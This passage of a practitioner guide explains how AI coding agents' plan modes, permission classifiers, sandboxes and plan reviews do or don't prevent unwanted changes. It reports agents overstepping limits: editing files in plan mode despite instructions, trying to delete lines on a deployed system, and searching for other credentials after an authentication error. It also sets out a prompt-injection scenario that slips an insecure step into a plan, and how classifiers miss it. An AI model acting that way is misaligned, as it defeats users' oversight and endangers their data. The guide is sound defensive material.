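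In a folder under version control, Codex recommends the Auto preset, which lets it edit project files without asking. If the web shop's developer accepts that preset and then types /plan, the twelve files are probably protected only if the model follows its instructions not to edit. To enforce the block, the developer can select Read Only with /permissions before typing /plan, then confirm the result with /status, which displays the approval policy and the locations Codex can write to. Codex presents its plan in the chat, so it doesn't need write access to a plan file.

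### Reports of edits in Cursor's plan mode

Cursor users have complained on its forum that the agent edited files in plan mode. Each complaint is one user's account, and nobody has verified them independently, but some replies written on behalf of Cursor acknowledge a problem.

One user posted a screenshot from a November 2025 build of Cursor, showing four edited files with plan mode on. The reply in *Composer 1 agent edits files in Plan Mode instead of only* calls this "apparently a bug" and connects it to a broader problem with plan mode. The reply in *GPT-5.3 Codex Spark jumps over Plan mode* describes a known issue that users have reported with different models, and says one model is especially prone to it.

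In a reply in *Plan mode triggers code changes*, Cursor acknowledged that the agent does not always stay read-only in plan mode, particularly when a conversation is long. It had no date for a fix. Cursor had suggested starting a new chat before planning and wording requests more clearly, but the user had tried both without success.

Ambiguous wording is a recurring problem. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, a user of a March 2026 version reports asking for an update to the plan and getting code edits instead. The user whose model was especially prone to editing during planning had answered "Yes" when it asked about running the plan, which Cursor thinks probably triggered the edits. In both cases, the model apparently treated an ordinary chat message as permission to start. The first user proposed blocking edits until the user clicks a button, as the Excel prototype does.

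The most alarming account is *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed*, in which a user reports that the agent tried to delete lines from a file on a deployed system, minutes after a warning about the same kind of violation. Reminders not to edit had appeared several times, including immediately before the attempt. The command failed because the operating system required an administrator's password. If the account is accurate, a limit outside the model prevented the edit after repeated instructions had failed to stop the agent.

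These reports don't show how often plan mode fails in Cursor, because people rarely post on a forum about sessions that went well, and some may have misread what happened. They also don't establish how Cursor implements the mode. The pattern fits a block that depends at least partly on the prompt, since conversation length and wording should make little difference if the harness checked every edit. In one thread, Cursor suggested adding a rule file with a more emphatic instruction not to edit. It said this reduces the problem but "does not fix the root cause", as one would expect if the block relies on prompt instructions.

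### How the tools compare

Some tools' makers don't describe clearly how edits are blocked during planning. GitHub says plan mode in Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, builds a plan before writing any code, but that description doesn't explain what happens if the agent tries to edit a file. A user who wants a definite block can start Copilot CLI with `--deny-tool=write`, which refuses all file-writing operations, though shell commands need a separate rule. According to GitHub, deny rules take precedence even when another option allows every tool. The `--available-tools` option shortens the list of tools available to the agent.

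Kipruto and colleagues describe read-only tools in Gemini CLI for reading files, searching their contents and finding them by name. They also mention custom policies that let users adapt plan mode. Their description leaves it unclear whether the harness removes the editing tools from the tool list or refuses calls to them.

| Tool and setting | What holds back edits during planning | When an edit can still go through | Source |
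|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, plan mode | Harness block and instruction | After the user approves a plan or leaves plan mode | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, plan mode with bypass permissions available | Instruction only | Whenever the model attempts one, unless a deny or ask rule applies | Anthropic |
| Codex, /plan alone | Instruction (inferred) | Wherever the current sandbox allows writing | OpenAI, Vaughan |
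| Codex, read-only with "on-request" | Operating-system sandbox | When the user or a reviewing agent approves it | OpenAI |
| Codex, read-only with "never" | Operating-system sandbox | After the user changes the settings | OpenAI |
| Copilot CLI, plan mode | Unclear | Unclear | GitHub |
| Copilot CLI with `--deny-tool=write` | Harness check on file-writing operations | Through tools that the rule doesn't cover | GitHub |
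| Cursor, plan mode | Unclear | Users report edits before approval, and Cursor acknowledges a problem | *Plan mode triggers code changes* |
| Gemini CLI, plan mode | Read-only tools, method of refusal unclear | Unclear | Kipruto and colleagues |
| OpenDev | The Planner's tool list | If the main agent edits without waiting for approval | Bui |
| Excel prototype | The Plan agent's tool list | After the user switches to the Act agent | Kumar and colleagues |

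The table describes particular versions, and makers change how the mode blocks edits without renaming it. A team that relies on the block should check the current documentation and then test that it works.

### A harmless check

The web shop's developer can test a tool in a minute or two, using a scratch file that nobody needs:

1. The developer opens a separate terminal, runs `git status` in the project and notes which files it lists.
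2. In plan mode, the developer asks the agent to create an empty file, plan-check.txt, in the project's main folder.
3. If the tool asks for permission to create the file, the developer answers no.
4. The developer runs `git status` again.

If plan-check.txt now appears as an untracked file, the edit went through. The developer can delete the file and should assume that this setup doesn't reliably block edits. If the tool asked for permission in step 3, approving the request would probably have let the edit through during planning, as with "on-request" in Codex.

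A missing file is harder to interpret, but the developer can check the conversation for an attempted tool call and an error in reply. An error from the harness or the operating system shows that something besides the model stopped the edit. If the model only answered that it cannot create files in plan mode, it may have lacked the tool, or it may have had the tool and followed an instruction that it might not follow next time.

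The check also misses some changes. `git status` does not normally list files that match the project's ignore rules, so the scratch file needs a name that those rules don't cover. Changes outside the project folder or in a database won't show up either. The check is worth repeating after an update or a change in start-up options. Because Cursor's reply specifically mentions longer conversations, a developer who plans in long sessions should also try it late in one.

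## Letting the agent run commands and read data while it plans

An agent that can't edit files can still do damage during planning if it can run shell commands, and it can leak data just by reading. But both abilities are useful. According to AgentScope, a framework for building agents, an agent can often explore code most freely with a shell, which helps it write a plan that will work in practice. For example, before the web shop's agent plans the move to a sessions table, it would help to run the login tests and see which ones already fail.

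### What a command's name leaves out

AgentScope's plan mode allows or blocks each call based only on the tool's name. An edit tool's name is enough to show that a call will change a file, but the same shell tool runs every command, including those that list files and those that delete them. Plan mode can't tell these calls apart, so it blocks the shell by default.

A harness that also checks the command can allow some that only read, such as `git log`, which shows a project's history, and block some that make changes, such as `git commit`, which adds to that history. But many commands start other programs or scripts, so the command alone doesn't show what will happen. `npm test`, the usual way to run the tests in a JavaScript project, looks up "test" in package.json and runs whatever the project's developers wrote there.

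The web shop's test script empties the local database, fills it with sample customers and then runs the tests. If the agent runs it during planning, the twelve files stay the same and `git status` shows nothing new, but the developer loses the accounts and orders they had entered by hand to try things out. In another project, the same two-word command might run a few calculations in memory and change nothing.

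Builds and other project scripts raise the same problem. A build usually writes an output folder, installing a package can run scripts that came with it, and a script named "preview" might email customers or call a payment service. The agent can read a script before running it, but nothing guarantees that it will.

### Five treatments of the shell

Toolmakers have settled on different compromises. The table shows how each affects the web shop's test command. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.

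| Shell during planning | Example | If the agent tries `npm test` | Cost to exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Continue | It can't run | No tests, builds or project scripts |
| Allowlist, with a prompt for everything else | Claude Code without auto mode | The developer decides | Interruptions |
| Classifier | Claude Code with auto mode | A second model decides | Short delays and some mistaken blocks |
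| Instruction only | OpenCode | It runs, by default | Almost none |
| Sandbox that denies writes | Codex in read-only mode | It can't write to disk unless someone approves an exception | Commands that need to write fail |

**No shell.** In plan mode, Continue lets the agent read and search files, view diffs and fetch web pages, but not run terminal commands. This protects the shop's database from the test script, but the agent has to plan without knowing which tests fail. Removing the shell also removes search programs such as grep and find, so the harness has to replace them. Rune, a small coding agent that blocks the shell, has separate tools for listing files, searching text and showing a repository's status and changes, according to its *Plan Mode* page. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* recommends running tests with the full agent rather than in plan mode. A developer can also run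 the tests and paste the output into the request.

Claude Code has an allowlist, a fixed set of commands that it recognises as read-only. Anthropic says the set includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` and the read-only forms of `git`. During planning without auto mode, any other command, such as `npm test`, prompts the developer to approve or refuse it. The prompt shows the command and a description such as "Run the test suite", but not what the script does. If the script resets a database, the prompt protects the data only if the developer remembers that. Allowlist rules match the text of a command, and Anthropic doesn't regard them as a security boundary.

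According to AgentScope, OpenCode blocks the plan agent's editing tools but lets it use the shell, relying on an instruction in the prompt to keep the commands read-only. OpenCode's documentation mostly supports this. The default rules in its permissions documentation begin by allowing every action, and the plan agent adds only a block on edits outside its plan folder, so a shell command can run without asking the user. However, OpenCode's *Agents* describes the plan agent's commands as "permission-controlled" without giving the default, and as of March 2026 the README said that the agent asks permission before running bash commands. The README may describe an older version, since OpenCode has changed its permission system. Users who want to approve shell commands first can add a rule that sets them to "ask".

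Under the December 2025 version of the prompt, in OpenCode's *tweak*, commands "may ONLY read/inspect", even if the user directly requests an edit. But a model could reasonably treat running the tests as inspection, especially if it hasn't read the script. AgentScope offers the same arrangement as an option, but describes the guarantee as softer and recommends combining it with a sandboxed file system.

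A **read-only sandbox** blocks the reset if the shop's database is a file in the project. More often, a database is a separate server program that runs outside the sandbox. The script sends the server a request, and the server changes its own files. Only a limit on network access can stop that. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex turns network access off by default, but the developer should check that the limit also covers a database on the same machine.

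The sandbox also blocks the temporary files and caches that tests often need, and the agent may mistake the resulting failures for faults in the code. If the developer then approves `npm test` as an exception, the script runs without those limits and resets the database after all.

However a tool handles commands during planning, the same rules need to cover subagents. In Claude Code, a subagent that starts during planning stays in plan mode. AgentScope's subagents do not inherit the read-only restriction, which the project lists as a known gap. OpenCode's subagents follow their own permissions, so a rule against shell commands belongs at the top level of the configuration, where it applies to every agent.

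### How the classifier decides during planning

When auto mode is available, Claude Code's classifier reviews shell commands during planning unless the user turns this off with the setting `useAutoModeDuringPlan`. Many users will get this review without choosing it, because version 2.1.283 extended the auto mode default to all interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. As with edits, commands issued during planning normally run unchecked in a session with bypass permissions available.

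Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the review. For a command such as `npm test`, it works roughly like this:

1. The harness first applies the user's own rules, which can refuse a command, force a prompt or let the command run.
2. If no rule settles the matter and the command isn't one the harness recognises as read-only, the classifier receives it. The classifier also receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, apart from file reads and searches.
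3. The classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding.
4. An approved command runs. After a block, the agent can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user.

Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the classifier so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also withholds tool results, such as the contents of files, so that hostile text in a file can't influence the classifier directly.

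In the web shop, the second omission could lead the classifier to approve a command that resets the database. The agent may have read in package.json that the tests do this, but the classifier receives neither the file nor the agent's comments on it. It receives `npm test` after a request about login sessions, which looks harmless. Its default rules also target dangerous actions, such as production migrations and the destruction of existing files, and permit ordinary file operations in the project. Anthropic lists no stricter rules for planning, so the classifier's approval doesn't mean that a command is read-only.

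The developer can supply the missing information by writing "Don't run the tests, they reset my database" in the request. The classifier treats this as a reason to block the command, even if its default rules would allow it. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and drop the message, which can remove the protection. The developer can also put the warning in CLAUDE.md, the project's file of standing instructions, because the classifier receives that file too.

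Neither warning helps if the developer has already told Claude Code to stop asking about the tests. The approval prompt for `npm test` offers that choice, and Claude Code saves it as a rule for all later sessions in the repository. During planning, a command that such a rule approves skips the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created at least one saved rule for shell commands. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python script, but keeps narrow ones like a rule for `npm test`. The web shop's developer can prevent the tests from running unprompted by adding an "ask" rule for the test command, which overrides the saved permission and forces a prompt whether or not the classifier is on.

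Anthropic has measured how often the classifier errs, though not specifically during planning. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, so it seldom interrupts ordinary work. It let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The present rates may differ, because the set of 52 is small and the classifier in the test ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the current default is Sonnet 5. Anthropic advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review where the stakes are high, although users accept 93% of manual prompts.

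### Who decides that an outside tool is read-only

Agents can also reach databases, issue trackers and document stores through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a program that provides tools, which the harness adds to the model's list. Kipruto and colleagues write that in Gemini CLI's plan mode, the agent can use read-only MCP tools to read a GitHub issue or inspect the structure of a Postgres database.

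The label "read-only" comes from whoever wrote the server. In its documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, Anthropic says that during planning the classifier reviews calls to MCP tools "that their server marks read-only", but it describes no test of whether the label is true. Such a test would be difficult because the service does the work outside the harness, which receives only a reply. The classifier may still block a call to a mislabeled tool, but it has to judge from the tool's name and inputs. When the classifier's review is off, the user or the program that runs the agent must approve the call.

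Other tools rely on the label differently, or not at all:

- Continue makes all MCP tools available in plan mode. Its agent can't run `npm test`, but if the user has connected a tool that closes GitHub issues, the agent can apparently use it while planning.
- Codex always asks for approval when a tool's label warns of destructive effects, even if the label also calls the tool read-only. This resolves contradictory labels in favour of caution, but it can't catch a destructive tool without a warning.
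- OpenCode's default rules allow MCP tools along with everything else.

As with the live database at Replit, limited credentials give a firmer guarantee than tool labels. If the MCP server logs in to the web shop's database with a read-only account, a mislabeled tool can't change the data. If a service doesn't offer read-only accounts, the developer can disconnect its MCP server until planning is over.

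### Secrets in what the agent reads

When the agent reads a file during planning, the file doesn't change, but the harness adds its contents to the conversation. Unless the model runs on the developer's own machine, the harness then sends the conversation, including any password in the file, to the company that runs the model. The agent may also repeat the password in the plan, and the harness may save it in a transcript.

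The web shop keeps its database address and password in a settings file called .env. An agent working out how the shop connects to its database has a good reason to open that file. OpenCode asks the user before letting the agent read it. Claude Code's classifier rules allow the agent to read the file and to send a credential to the service it belongs to, but they block commands that print a working credential into the transcript.

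In Claude Code, the developer can forbid reading the `.env` file with a deny rule for `Read(./.env)`. A `.claudeignore` file has no effect. The deny rule covers Claude Code's file tools and the file commands it recognises, but not a program that opens the file itself, as the shop's test script does to find the database. A sandbox can block the program too, but then the tests can't connect to the database.

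Files outside the project also need attention, because a developer's home folder often holds keys to other systems. By default, OpenCode's agents can read outside the project without asking the developer. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the first time one of its file tools reads outside the working folders, and the developer can block all such reads from then on.

Agents sometimes search for credentials. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. The PocketOS deletion began in a similar way. Blocking edits in plan mode does not stop such a search, and a token the agent finds while planning normally stays in its context when editing begins.

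An agent can send a secret out without a shell, because a web address or search query can contain text the agent has just read. Continue's plan mode, for instance, has no terminal but can fetch web pages. During planning, Claude Code's classifier reviews web fetches and searches as well as shell commands.

### Hidden instructions that change the plan

Prompt injection is an attempt to change what an agent does by hiding instructions in material it reads. The material can be a web page or an issue written by a stranger, or part of the repository itself, such as the documentation for a library that somebody copied in. An agent in plan mode reads a lot of this material before it writes anything.

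Suppose a file in a library that the web shop uses contains a note telling AI agents that any change to login sessions must keep accepting the old cookies "for compatibility". The agent adds this as a step in its plan, and it looks like a sensible precaution to the developer. After the change, anyone with a stolen cookie can still log in, although the database table was partly meant to let the server end such sessions.

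Claude Code has two defences. A probe scans tool results for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent, and if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the result. The classifier judges actions without seeing the hostile text. Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past both, which is much harder than getting past either. That holds when the attack needs a dangerous command, but a misleading step in a plan needs no command during planning, so the classifier may have nothing to block. If the probe also misses the note, only the developer can catch the step before the plan is approved, and they may approve it along with the rest.

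*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a plan-then-execute pattern in which the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted data. Text it reads later can affect the content of a step, such as the wording of a message, but can't add a new step. Despite the similar name, plan mode lacks this protection, because the agent reads first and hostile text can influence which steps enter the plan.

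A coding agent can't easily adopt the stricter order. The web shop's agent found its twelve files by searching, so a plan written before the search couldn't have listed them or fitted the new table to the existing code. The developer can still use part of the idea by writing down, before exploration starts, what must be true at the end, for example that the server rejects all old cookies. A planned step that contradicts this is then easy to spot.

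Reading less untrusted material also helps. Codex answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, unless the user changes the setting or gives Codex full access. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injected instructions but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. For the sessions task, the agent probably doesn't need the web.

### A set-up for exploring with commands

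The developer can give the agent a working shell and still limit what a bad command or a hidden instruction can do. The following order works for the web shop:

1. **Make a disposable copy of the code.** A fresh Git clone in a container or a separate folder is enough for most projects. It leaves out files that the project has never committed, which normally include .env. The copy also needs its own empty database. If its settings point to the developer's usual database, the tests will reset that one, even though they run in the copy. With a separate database, the agent can run `npm test` as often as it likes.

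2. **Turn the network off for commands.** The harness still has to reach the model, so the limit should apply to the programs the agent starts and not to the harness. The test database needs an exception unless it runs inside the same isolated environment. Web search, web fetching and MCP servers often have separate switches, and turning off the network for shell commands may leave them working. If a build needs to download packages, the developer can install them before the agent starts. Codex's cloud version works this way, with a set-up phase that has network access and an agent phase that by default has none.

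3. **Give the agent a read-only account for any database with data worth keeping.** The agent can then look at the real structure of the customer table, and the database refuses every change. A read-only account still exposes whatever it can read. To design the sessions table, the agent needs the names and types of the columns but no customer's address, so the account should have access to as little of the data as possible.

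4. **Remove production credentials.** This check comes last because each earlier step can bring a credential in, for example when somebody copies a settings file to get the tests running. The developer should look through the environment variables, the configuration files and the accounts behind any MCP servers. A container doesn't make this step unnecessary. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in one with full access, a malicious project can send out anything available inside, including Codex's own credentials.

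For a small task in familiar code, the four steps together may take longer than the planning. A developer who has time for only one should remove the production credentials, since the others mostly protect things on one machine that the developer can rebuild. The web shop's developer could then leave the tests out of the planning session and let the agent work from the code alone.

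## Reviewing the plan before approving it

When the agent finishes exploring, it shows its plan and waits for the developer's response. The developer can catch only the faults visible in the plan, so the review depends on what the agent wrote as well as how carefully the developer reads it.

### What a plan should contain

Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, considers a plan ready for approval when it covers eight items. For the web shop, they might look like this:

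1. **Outcome and exclusions.** The server will hold the record of which customers are logged in. Staff logins stay as they are.
2. **Sources.** The agent takes session.js as the authority on how logins work now, and the live table structure as the authority on customer data.
3. **Everything that will change.** This means systems as well as files, so the list has twelve files and a database.
4. **Steps in order.** The new table has to exist before the code that uses it goes live.
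5. **Open decisions.** Only the developer can say what should happen to customers who are logged in during the changeover.
6. **Tests.** For software, Soldani wants automated tests and direct observation of the result, such as logging in on a phone and a laptop.
7. **Outside effects.** These include anything that customers or other systems will notice.
8. **Rollback.** The plan needs a way back if logins stop working.

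The list is one practitioner's advice and doesn't come from an experiment, but it is a useful prompt for the reviewer because an agent can work out some of these items from the code much more easily than others. For example, the agent can find which files read the cookie, but not whether it is acceptable for the shop to sign its customers out on a Saturday. It is therefore more likely to miss outside effects and open decisions.

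A plan with all eight items can also become too long to read. Kumar and colleagues told their Excel agent to write at most seven one-sentence steps and leave out low-level details. That suits a budget spreadsheet, but seven sentences would hardly cover twelve files and a database. The web shop's developer could ask for a short summary first, with the details below. Soldani warns against approving a plan because it is long or confident.

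### Plans that developers have saved

Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, looked at what real plans contain. In May 2026 they searched 36,710 GitHub repositories for text files in the folders .claude/plans, .cursor/plans and .gemini/plans. An earlier project had selected these repositories for signs of serious engineering work.

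The collection contains 85 plans from ten repositories. One Salesforce repository held 66 of them, and a single developer contributed 64 of those. The collection therefore reflects a few people's habits more than plans in general. It also omits plans kept on developers' machines or in other folders.

The 85 plans ranged from 14 to 901 lines, with an average of 876 words. Abubakar and colleagues sorted the plans' main sections into nine categories. Implementation steps appeared in 54 plans, files and locations in 46, and testing in 40. The researchers suggest a quick check that a plan has all three, since a plan that lacks any of them probably gives the agent too little guidance. At least 45 plans would fail that check because they have no testing section, although some may describe their tests under a different heading.

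None of the nine categories covers rollback or outside effects. The researchers built the categories from headings that appeared in at least two repositories, so a few plans may have had a rollback section without its own category. But a reviewer can't count on an agent to include one unasked.

The study can't show whether any of these plans helped. The repositories don't record whether a person reviewed a plan or whether the agent followed it, and nobody changed 78 of the 85 files after saving them. Abubakar and colleagues call the effect on outcomes the most pressing open question. They propose comparing how quickly changes with and without a plan get merged in the Salesforce repository, and how often developers later revert them.

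### Four checks on the web shop's plan

Suppose the web shop's agent presents this plan, followed by a list of the twelve files:

1. Create a sessions table with columns for the session ID, the customer ID and the expiry time.
2. Change session.js so that the cookie holds only a session ID, which the server looks up in the table.
3. Update the other eleven files to use the new functions in session.js.
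4. Remove the last_seen column from the customers table, because the sessions table replaces it.
5. Run `npm test` and fix any failures.

The plan has steps, locations and tests, so it passes the three-part readiness check. But it would sign out every customer, and it has no rollback. Four checks reveal these faults and several others.

The developer opens the files the plan relies on, starting with session.js because most of the other steps depend on it. The file shows that the current cookie holds the customer's shopping basket as well as their ID. The new table has no column for a basket, so step 2 would empty every basket in the shop. The developer could ask the agent what the cookie contains, but an agent that overlooked the basket once may do so again. Reading the files is safer, and one or two are often enough.

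**A reviewer should separate decisions from defaults.** Some choices in a plan come from the user, some from the agent after weighing alternatives, and some are just the first thing the model produced. In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, a blog post about working with Claude Code, Leth (2026) complains that nothing in the text shows which is which, because a considered choice and an arbitrary one "arrive in the same tone of voice."

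The developer can go through the plan and check who made each choice. The developer chose the expiry time when the agent asked about it during planning. The plan also switches to the new cookie all at once, but nobody chose that. When the developer asks what the alternatives were, the agent explains that the old cookies contain no session ID. The lookup in step 2 will therefore fail for every customer logged in when the new code goes live, and they will all have to log in again.

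The shop could instead accept old cookies for a week and create a new session for each customer who arrives with one. That is more convenient for customers, but during that week a thief with a stolen cookie could get a new session too. Either choice is defensible, and the developer should be the one to make it. A tool can make such choices easier to find. In Kumar and colleagues' prototype, if a user skips one of the agent's questions, the agent makes an assumption and states it in the plan.

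The wording of the developer's questions also matters. Leth advises asking twice whether a design could be simpler, because the model's first reply usually defends the existing design. But he finds that the model also tends to agree with his objections when it was right, and then explains why his view is better. His rule is that whenever the model changes its position, it must name what prompted the change. A neutral question, such as "What happens to customers who are logged in when this goes live?", avoids part of the problem because it doesn't suggest an answer for the model to agree with.

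**The developer should check for irreversible steps.** Step 4 deletes the data in the last_seen column. Git can restore the code that used the column, but not the dates in it. The reason given for the step is also wrong, because the sessions table records current logins, not when an inactive customer last visited. Moving the sessions doesn't require this step, so the developer can remove it from the plan.

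Step 5 resets the local database, though nothing in the plan's text indicates this. The developer needs to know what each command in a plan runs and which database it will access.

**The developer checks for omissions** by comparing the plan with the eight-item list, because a missing item is hard to notice from reading the plan alone. This plan has no rollback, so the developer asks how to go back if logins fail after the release. Reverting the code isn't enough, because the old code can't read the new cookies of customers who have logged in since the release, and they would be signed out a second time.

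Reviewers find other omissions only by thinking about how people will use the product. Leth's agent once proposed storing a user's list of categories in an app's settings. Leth asked what would happen if the user had two devices. The settings didn't sync, so the categories wouldn't have either, and the list had to move into the app's main data model. He notes that asking the question took no knowledge of the programming framework, only experience of apps that sync.

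The same question applies to the tests. In the web shop, every test starts with a new login in a freshly filled database, and none starts with an old cookie. They would all pass even though the release would sign out every customer. Leth describes a similar case in which the model wrote a test for a situation that could not occur in his app. The test passed each time, which made a mistaken design look confirmed.

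The developer now chooses "No, keep planning" and asks for changes. The revised plan differs from the first in five ways:

- The sessions table has a column for the basket.
- The new cookie has a different name. For one week, the server accepts old cookies, creates sessions from them and leaves them in the browser.
- The last_seen column stays.
- The tests run against a separate database and include a customer who arrives with an old cookie.
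- If logins fail, the developer reverts the code. Customers who were logged in before the release still have their old cookies, which the old code can read.

The revision introduces a new fault. A customer who logs out during that week loses the new cookie but keeps the old one, so the next request logs them back in. Logging out has to delete both. The developer should therefore recheck every step that has changed, even if the agent has dealt with the objections.

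All this takes much longer than the three minutes assumed earlier for planning, and it isn't worth doing for a small change in familiar code. A developer with little time should look for irreversible steps first, because version control can undo most of the other mistakes before they reach customers.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested how well people review single commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

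The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition seems to make testers less attentive, but it can't fully explain why they approved dangerous commands, because most testers did so even near the start.

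This is the vendor's own study, published in support of a change to its product. The testers had no project of their own to protect and may have been more careless than a developer whose customers depend on the code. Willison (2026), an independent commentator, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He also points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

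The test did not examine plans directly. Its dangerous command appeared alone in a prompt, whereas a fault in a plan appears among other steps, which the user has a reason to read. Anthropic reports that in real use, users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of permission prompts, slightly more than the 93% in its earlier account.

Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users look at plans more closely. That is plausible, but the two rates would differ even if users paid equal attention to both. Most permission prompts are for safe, routine commands that deserve approval. A first plan more often needs changes, and Claude Code users can reject a plan just to ask for them. The 39% figure also doesn't show whether users rejected the right plans.

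### How often people distrust a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. Its 248 participants used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a flight and setting an alarm. The agent's initial plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first accepted the plan and the agent's actions without changes. The second could edit the plan, the third could correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, and the fourth could do both. Every participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted an answer as well calibrated if the participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

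| Share of well-calibrated answers | Range across the four groups |
|---|---|
| Three tasks with flawed initial plans | 3% to 27% |
| Three tasks with correct initial plans | 75% to 97% |

Most participants trusted whatever plan they saw, so they scored high on the correct plans and low on the flawed ones. Being able to edit a plan did not make their trust significantly more accurate.

A flawed plan can look reasonable, as the currency task shows. The user wanted to make two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, the agent never completed the task correctly, yet between 80% and 89% of participants trusted the plan.

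The measure is too strict for some tasks. The plan for paying a credit card bill was also flawed, but the agent still got the right result more than 70% of the time when nobody edited the plan. Trusting that plan was reasonable, even though the researchers counted it as a mistake.

Editing had mixed results. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. In the currency task, their edits raised the share of correct outcomes from zero to between 10% and 13%. In the alarm task, where the plans were already good, edits lowered it from at least 89% to between 75% and 82%. A reviewer who feels obliged to change something can therefore make a plan worse, which is a reason to ask a question before rewriting a step.

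The earlier rule on when to plan assumed that the user catches 60% of wrong approaches, but in the groups that couldn't edit, at most 21% of participants distrusted any one flawed plan. For the web shop's refactor, with the other figures unchanged, planning stops being worthwhile if the developer catches fewer than 25% of wrong approaches.

A developer may well do better than the participants in the study by He and colleagues, who were recruited from a crowdsourcing site and had little to check a plan against except the task description and a list of possible actions. The web shop's developer knows the business and can open session.js. The study's agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. But a better model probably writes more convincing plans, and the faults that remain may be harder to see.

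### One plan approval or many action approvals

Approving a plan takes one decision, while approving each action might take dozens, so the user can spend more time on that decision. Anthropic's result about long sessions supports this, since its testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already answered. A plan also gives the reviewer more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different tools show when a user is asked for approval, and ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative. It finds that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line.

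Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a raw command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The most common problem, in 80 reports, was that users let actions run without looking at them. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects, as with the web shop's `npm test`.

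Developers also seem to review some things more closely than others. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough. The survey relies on self-reports and compares code with actions, not plans with actions. But if developers reserve close review for the substance of the work, a plan warrants it more than one of many shell commands.

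One argument against relying on plan approval is that users have limited attention and may skip parts of a long plan. Some of the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they don't always read an agent's reasoning closely, and skip it or give up on it when it takes too much time or attention. Users could treat an 876-word plan the same way. The agent also writes the plan, so the user is reviewing the agent's own account of what it will do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work from Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks that would use harmless-looking summaries to exploit people's readiness to trust a machine.

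A single approval also gives the user only one chance to catch a problem. If the web shop's developer misses the mass sign-out in the plan, no later prompt will show it unless the developer has kept some form of action approval. With manual approval of edits, the change to session.js would at least appear on the screen before it took effect.

Two findings suggest that checks during the work are worth keeping. In He and colleagues' trip-planning task, the plan was correct but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could correct the agent's actions got the right result 22% to 23% of the time, against 3% to 6% for the others. It was the only task in which being able to correct the agent's actions made a significant difference to the outcome. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate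 steps, rather than only at the end, reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. This result is not evidence against reviewing a plan at the start.

A reviewer probably pays closer attention to one plan than to each of many command prompts, but may still miss a fault in the plan. Neither Anthropic nor He and colleagues put the same fault into both a plan and a command prompt, so their detection rates can't show which kind of approval catches more faults.

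The two approvals also catch different mistakes, which is a better reason to use both than any of these percentages. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the plan before work begins and asking for confirmation again when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. The web shop's developer could approve the revised plan as a whole, let routine edits go ahead, and keep separate prompts for changing the live database and releasing the new code, which are few enough to read properly. The permissions granted with the plan's approval determine whether those prompts appear, so the developer should settle the permissions before approving the plan.

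## Moving from the approved plan to edits

When the user approves a plan, they accept the agent's approach, and the harness changes what the agent may do. The user has accepted only the work in the plan, but the new permissions apply to everything the agent does next, including work outside the plan.

### What each answer permits

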